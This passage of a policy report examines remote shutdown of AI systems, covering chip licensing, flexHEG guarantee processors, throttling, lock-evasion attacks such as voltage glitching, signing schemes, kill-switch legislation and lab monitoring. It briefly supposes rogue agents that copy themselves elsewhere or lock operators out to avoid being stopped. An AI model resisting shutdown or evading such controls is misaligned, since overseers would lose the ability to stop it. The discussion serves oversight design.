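RAND cited Intel On Demand, a program that let customers pay to activate features already present in a processor, as a commercial precedent. Intel is now discontinuing the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The program is still evidence that a company can sell chips with licensed functions, but it is no longer good evidence that customers will accept them.

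A third work from 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, is the most skeptical of remote disabling. It says the method could extend export controls beyond the sale, since a regulator could stop renewing licenses for chips that ended up in the wrong country. But Ansari reports that it also calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Ansari adds that the main objection is political, because many states would not accept a foreign authority being able to switch off their computers.

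### Flexible guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that could monitor everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data.

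Remote shutdown is optional in this scheme. Petrie and colleagues explain that governments could use the processors only to verify claims, which would give them no new power to coerce anyone. The processors could instead enforce rules, including a requirement for an operating license. Petrie and colleagues also propose that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the owner installs regular updates, for example every three months. Even without licenses, whoever approves the updates could therefore disable the chips, though slowly, by withholding approval.

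The reports suggest a limit on this power, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose license expired would return to basic rules that always permitted some kinds of work, such as computing on small clusters or running a particular model that authorities had approved as safe. This would protect owners from a government that withheld licenses for political reasons, but it would also weaken the off-switch. Exempting small clusters would leave the same gap as the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, because a dangerous agent could run on a small cluster. Petrie and colleagues also warn that nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the basic rules, because owners could not be forced to install the correction.

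The designers also acknowledge that a guarantee processor cannot detect what people do with a chip's output. If an AI system searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks much the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. An official would still need outside information to decide whose license to withhold.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing chips down instead of shutting them down. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, they cut performance by up to 80% by restricting parts of the memory system to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed. Different restrictions affected different stages of a language model's work. For example, extra delay in one memory cache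 slowed the stage that generates an answer but hardly affected the stage that reads the user's prompt.

Slowing a system gives officials time to investigate before they do anything drastic, but an agent slowed to a fifth of its normal speed is still running. The circuit can act in a single clock cycle once it receives a command from an outside authority, but Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI system or a hostile person might try to block that command.

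### Protecting the lock from the chip's owner

A license is only useful if the owner cannot remove the lock. This is hard to ensure because the owner has the chip and may have years to work on it. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, warned that an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract its secrets.

Firmware licenses are the quickest option to introduce but also the easiest to defeat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the manufacturer's signature, which can make the check pass by mistake. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check. An attacker would also have to make this work reliably on thousands of chips to gain much computing power.

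The embedded design that Petrie proposed in 2025 spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip to give an attacker much more work. Each circuit controls an essential part of the chip's work and needs its own license, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the parts around them. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The circuits store only public keys, so a thief has no secret to extract. Each circuit also generates a random number for every license request, and the license works only for that number, so an owner cannot use it twice.

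The design aims to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from using more than 10,000 chips without authorization. Petrie treats defense against a government as a more ambitious goal. Focusing on large numbers of chips is reasonable for preventing a large training run, but an attacker who unlocked a few dozen chips could still run a model on them. Faulty security circuits could also block lawful use.

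FlexHEG relies on the enclosure instead. If someone opened it, sensors would trigger the erasure of the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues want this self-destruct mechanism to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. Companies already sell small security devices with similar protection. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under the US government's standard. They found no publicly known attack on these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. AI chips would be harder to enclose because they produce so much heat.

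The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said it was essential that nobody could bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. The 2025 reports relax this requirement. They accept that early versions may be less secure, and say that visible evidence of tampering is enough for some purposes. Ansari likewise recommends tamper evidence backed by inspections, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is sensible for a treaty, where the aim is to catch violators, but less suitable for an emergency shutdown, because inspectors might not discover the tampering until it is too late to stop the AI.

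Governments would also have to trust the manufacturer to build each chip as designed, without hidden changes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm this and finds that no single technique is sufficient.

### How close the technology is

Little working hardware exists. According to Wired (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security showed in November 2023 how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power consumption. By June 2026, Petrie and a colleague, Peter Drotos, had also posted a security-circuit design online. None of these is an AI chip that stops working when its license expires.

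In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Hardware off-switches are in the second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Cloud companies' ability to suspend a customer's account is in the highest. Barnett and colleagues likewise rated controls inside chips as much less ready than controls at data centers.

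Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the estimate was written, the new chips would displace the old ones for frontier development between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Older chips would remain useful for inference even longer, so a rogue agent could still run on unlicensed hardware.

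Because of these delays, several designers recommend starting with something simpler. In 2024 Petrie thought firmware licenses could be ready within a year. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call flexHEG conceptual and favor working on offline licensing in parallel. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding guarantee processors to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the component that connects each chip to the network.

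### Who would sign the licenses

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips can run. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest licenses could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments.

Requiring more signatures makes a stop command harder to abuse, because more governments have to agree before any chips stop. But it makes a license easier to abuse, because fewer governments have to refuse to sign a renewal before the chips stop. If a renewal needs signatures from k of n governments, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to shut the chips down.

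Suppose five governments hold keys for signing the licenses that chips need to run. If all five have to sign, any one of them can shut down every chip. If one signature is enough, a shutdown requires all five to refuse, but a thief with one stolen key could license any chip indefinitely. If three have to sign, a shutdown requires three refusals, and forging a license requires three stolen keys. A majority rule therefore protects against abuse better than unanimity does.

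Ansari places a related idea, joint approval of large training runs, in the lowest category of readiness. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what happens if one signatory does not respond. With licenses, a government's failure to answer has the same effect as a refusal. Losing the keys would be worse. Petrie notes that destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips, and recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

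Ansari compares joint approval to the "two-person rule" for launching nuclear weapons, which prevents one person from acting alone. Permissive action links are a closer match for a chip that needs a license. These coded locks on many US nuclear weapons prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The United States began installing them in the early 1960s, first on weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have delivered in a war. The crews do not keep the codes and would receive them through the military chain of command after the president authorized the weapons' use.

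The locks show that a government can separate possession of a dangerous machine from permission to use it. An allied crew with the weapon, the aircraft and the training could still not arm the weapon without American consent. An operating license would put the owner of an AI chip in a similar position. The locks are a good precedent for requiring consent from someone other than the holder. They are a weaker precedent for sharing the power to consent among rival states, because the codes for permissive action links belong to one government and the locks strengthen its president's control over the weapons.

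The comparison also fails in practical ways. The United States owns its few thousand nuclear weapons and keeps them under armed guard, while millions of AI chips belong to private companies, some of which might want to remove the lock. A nuclear weapon is supposed to stay locked, so a missing code does no harm, but a chip is supposed to run all day, and its users lose service if its license does not arrive. Chips would also need far more messages. For the embedded design, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security circuits each and two licenses per circuit per day, which comes to two billion licenses a day over ordinary networks.

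## The case against: security, abuse of power and industry resistance

There are three main objections to remote shutdown. The first is security, because a licensing service that sent billions of messages a day to AI chips would attract hackers and hostile governments. Critics also fear that officials would use shutdowns against companies they dislike, and that foreign customers would stop buying American chips.

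### A target for attackers

David Reber Jr., chief security officer of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the security case in an August 2025 company statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber calls built-in controls of this kind "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argues that they create a single point of failure, whereas sound security relies on several layers of defense, and compares them to a car dealer keeping "a remote control for the parking brake". The statement lists machines that contain Nvidia processors, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

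That list is much broader than the proposals. The CNAS design, for example, would cover only high-performance AI chips for data centers, so a hospital scanner would keep working. But hospitals and banks also buy services that run in data centers, and an attacker who disabled the chips there could still seriously harm both.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for encrypted telephones and the government announced in 1993. The chip scrambled calls, but two government agencies would each keep half of its key so that police with legal authority could listen in. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need in order to find the right key. The chip at the other end would not work unless the block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories,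 showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock.

Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control, but it did not let outsiders listen to calls. It is therefore a good warning that owners will look for ways around chip licenses. It is weaker evidence that criminals would take over a shutdown system, since no theft of the stored Clipper keys ever became public. Clipper also sold badly, partly because buyers distrusted a phone that the American government could tap. Buyers might also distrust a chip that the government could disable.

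Nvidia also says that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. Operating licenses would not be secret, however, because owners would know about them and outside experts could inspect the design. A license could also require signatures from several governments, and an attacker who took control of the network between the licensing service and the chips could not forge them.

An attacker could eventually stop the chips by blocking license renewals. A mistake could have a similar effect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airports. The update was authentic and came through the company's normal channel, so a signature check would not have prevented the failure.

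These risks mostly concern chips. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would order a company to stop its own model, and the Act would not create a technical channel between the government and any computer. A hacker who broke into the department could send a false order, but the company could call to check it. Data centers could be required to follow a similar process, with on-site staff cutting the power after confirming the order. This would be slower than an automatic signal but much harder to attack.

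The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that even the Act would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without fixing the problem it addresses. Its authors, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. They imagine a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. A switch in the developer's software might well fail in that scenario, but a switch on the building's power supply would not depend on those passwords. The example is therefore a stronger objection to developer-level shutdown than to a requirement on data centers.

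A shutdown can also weaken security even when nobody misuses it. The US government cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to prevent cyberattacks, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that the decision hurt cyber defenders, who had been using the same models. Feldgoise and colleagues argue more generally that the broader a shutdown is, the more collateral damage it may cause. Closing a data center full of unrelated customers is among the broadest options.

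### A weapon against disfavored companies

Even if no hacker could capture the switch, the government that held it might abuse it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would decide on a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it would be justified. They also cite a recent poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

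The letter Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on June 12 shows why critics worry about abuse of power. It applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had applied export controls to an AI model in this way before.

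There were reasons to suspect retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said instead that Anthropic had refused to fix a grave flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government had published neither its evidence nor its legal basis.

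Rasser (2026), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, disagrees in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* with critics who would deny the government a shutdown power. The June shutdown lasted 18 days and needed no new law, so Rasser argues that refusing to pass one would not prevent abuse. Rasser does not assume that the motive was retaliation, but still faults the process because Amazon, which both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, had reported the flaw privately to a cabinet secretary. This is persuasive as an argument for rules, but a new power helps only if its rules are stricter than those on the powers officials already have.

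The AI Kill Switch Act restricts the government more than the export rules do in one respect, because an emergency order requires a covered incident, and the flaw Amazon reported probably would not qualify. But the Act would not repeal the export rules, so the government could still use them. The Act also defines loss of control so broadly that a hostile Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at almost any large developer.

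The Act's appeal rules give a company limited protection. Under the House of Representatives bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. A company could therefore spend a week under the order and then be refused, without reasons, by the same official who issued it.

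It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill does not prevent the court from suspending an order during its review, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no expiry date for orders. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that either.

Only the company that receives the order has these rights. In June the first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic decided to cooperate with the government instead of suing. A developer that depends on the government for contracts and permits may often make the same choice, and its customers cannot appeal under the Act themselves.

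Rasser proposes tighter limits. A new agency would have 72 hours to check a reported threat, after which it could issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and issued a written decision within 30 days. The agency's leaders would serve fixed terms so that a president could not easily replace them. The agency would also need far more money. The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

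Anthropic has circulated a bill in Congress that would protect companies even more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

| | What the government must show | When a court is involved | If officials miss a deadline |
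|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | No published finding | After the order, if someone sues | No deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | After the order, if the company asks | The order continues |
| Rasser's proposal | A finding confirmed by independent experts | After the order | The order lapses |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the model is blocked | The model stays available |

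Going to court first makes sense when the government wants to keep a risky model off the market, because a few days' delay may do little harm. It works badly during an attack, because an agent could copy itself elsewhere during the hearing. A possible compromise is to let officials order an immediate shutdown that expires after, say, three days unless a judge extends it. A government could still silence a service for three days, but it would need to persuade a judge to silence it for 18 days.

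Some opponents object to slowing AI at all. The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. This is a serious objection to a halt lasting decades, as in MIRI's draft treaty, but a much weaker one to stopping a single malfunctioning system for a few days.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested a system in which industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. Each signature would apply to every chip at once, so the signatories could not disable one company's chips without disabling everyone's. The same feature would make the system useless against a single rogue agent unless governments were willing to stop all large-scale AI.

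### Foreign buyers and the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, offered little evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies mature, but it did not describe a specific flaw.

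Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published Reber's statement within a week. In August, Chinese authorities still urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. But if an unproven allegation can discourage buyers, a law requiring a shutdown function would probably discourage them more. Nvidia could also no longer deny that the function existed.

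The June shutdown gave other countries a similar reason for distrust, although it involved models rather than chips. CEPA reports that it angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Rasser adds that many allies are already trying to reduce their dependence on American technology, and that cheaper Chinese models make switching easier. Keeping shutdown powers out of chips would therefore not remove the trade problem, because a government can also damage confidence by cutting off a service.

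### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to requiring controls on exported chips, but only to detect smuggling. The version of the Chip Security Act in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, meaning a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be an inspection, a trusted company's written assurance that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check over the internet.

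Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. If an exporter says a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the chip's reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but could not make it appear closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. To fake a location in Singapore, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from another device there.

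A chip that fails the location check keeps running. The department may learn that the chip is missing, and can investigate or refuse the buyer further exports, but it cannot turn the chip off. To do that, it would need to combine the check with something like an operating license.

The June text leaves that step out. It does not direct the department to require anything that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing blocks a chip from working outside an approved area). It also does not apply to chips in the United States, so it would not address a rogue agent in an American data center. The exclusion is not quite a ban, because the department would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could later require some of them.

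The bill has broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1. In August, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups had urged House leaders to keep it in the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed it on December 3. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it. As of December 4, the measure was not yet law, and the final text of the defense bill was still to come.

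Supporters also answer the trade objection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. With the checks, they could approve more sales. This argument may persuade buyers who are willing to disclose where their chips are, but it is less likely to persuade those who worry that the US government could switch the chips off.

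### What the companies say and do

The chip industry's resistance to tracking has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

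According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This is a notable change from Reber's statement, which had praised software that customers choose to use. But the software monitors chips, which does not amount to support for disabling them.

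AI developers have been more open to government intervention than Nvidia. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the power "to block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for outside assessment and protection against political favoritism, neither of which was evident in the order.

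Developers are also building their own shutdown systems. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". When its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Axios, OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A shutdown system is of little use if operators don't know when to use it. Anthropic has concentrated on detection, with mixed results. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, its monitors missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

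Companies may oppose a shutdown requirement more because of its cost than on principle. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects some companies to resist because adding shutdown functions to existing systems is expensive and difficult. Yet some business customers already ask AI vendors for similar functions in their contracts. MuleSoft, a business software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request or an entire company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Customers who ask for these functions want to decide when to stop an AI system, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give that decision to the government.
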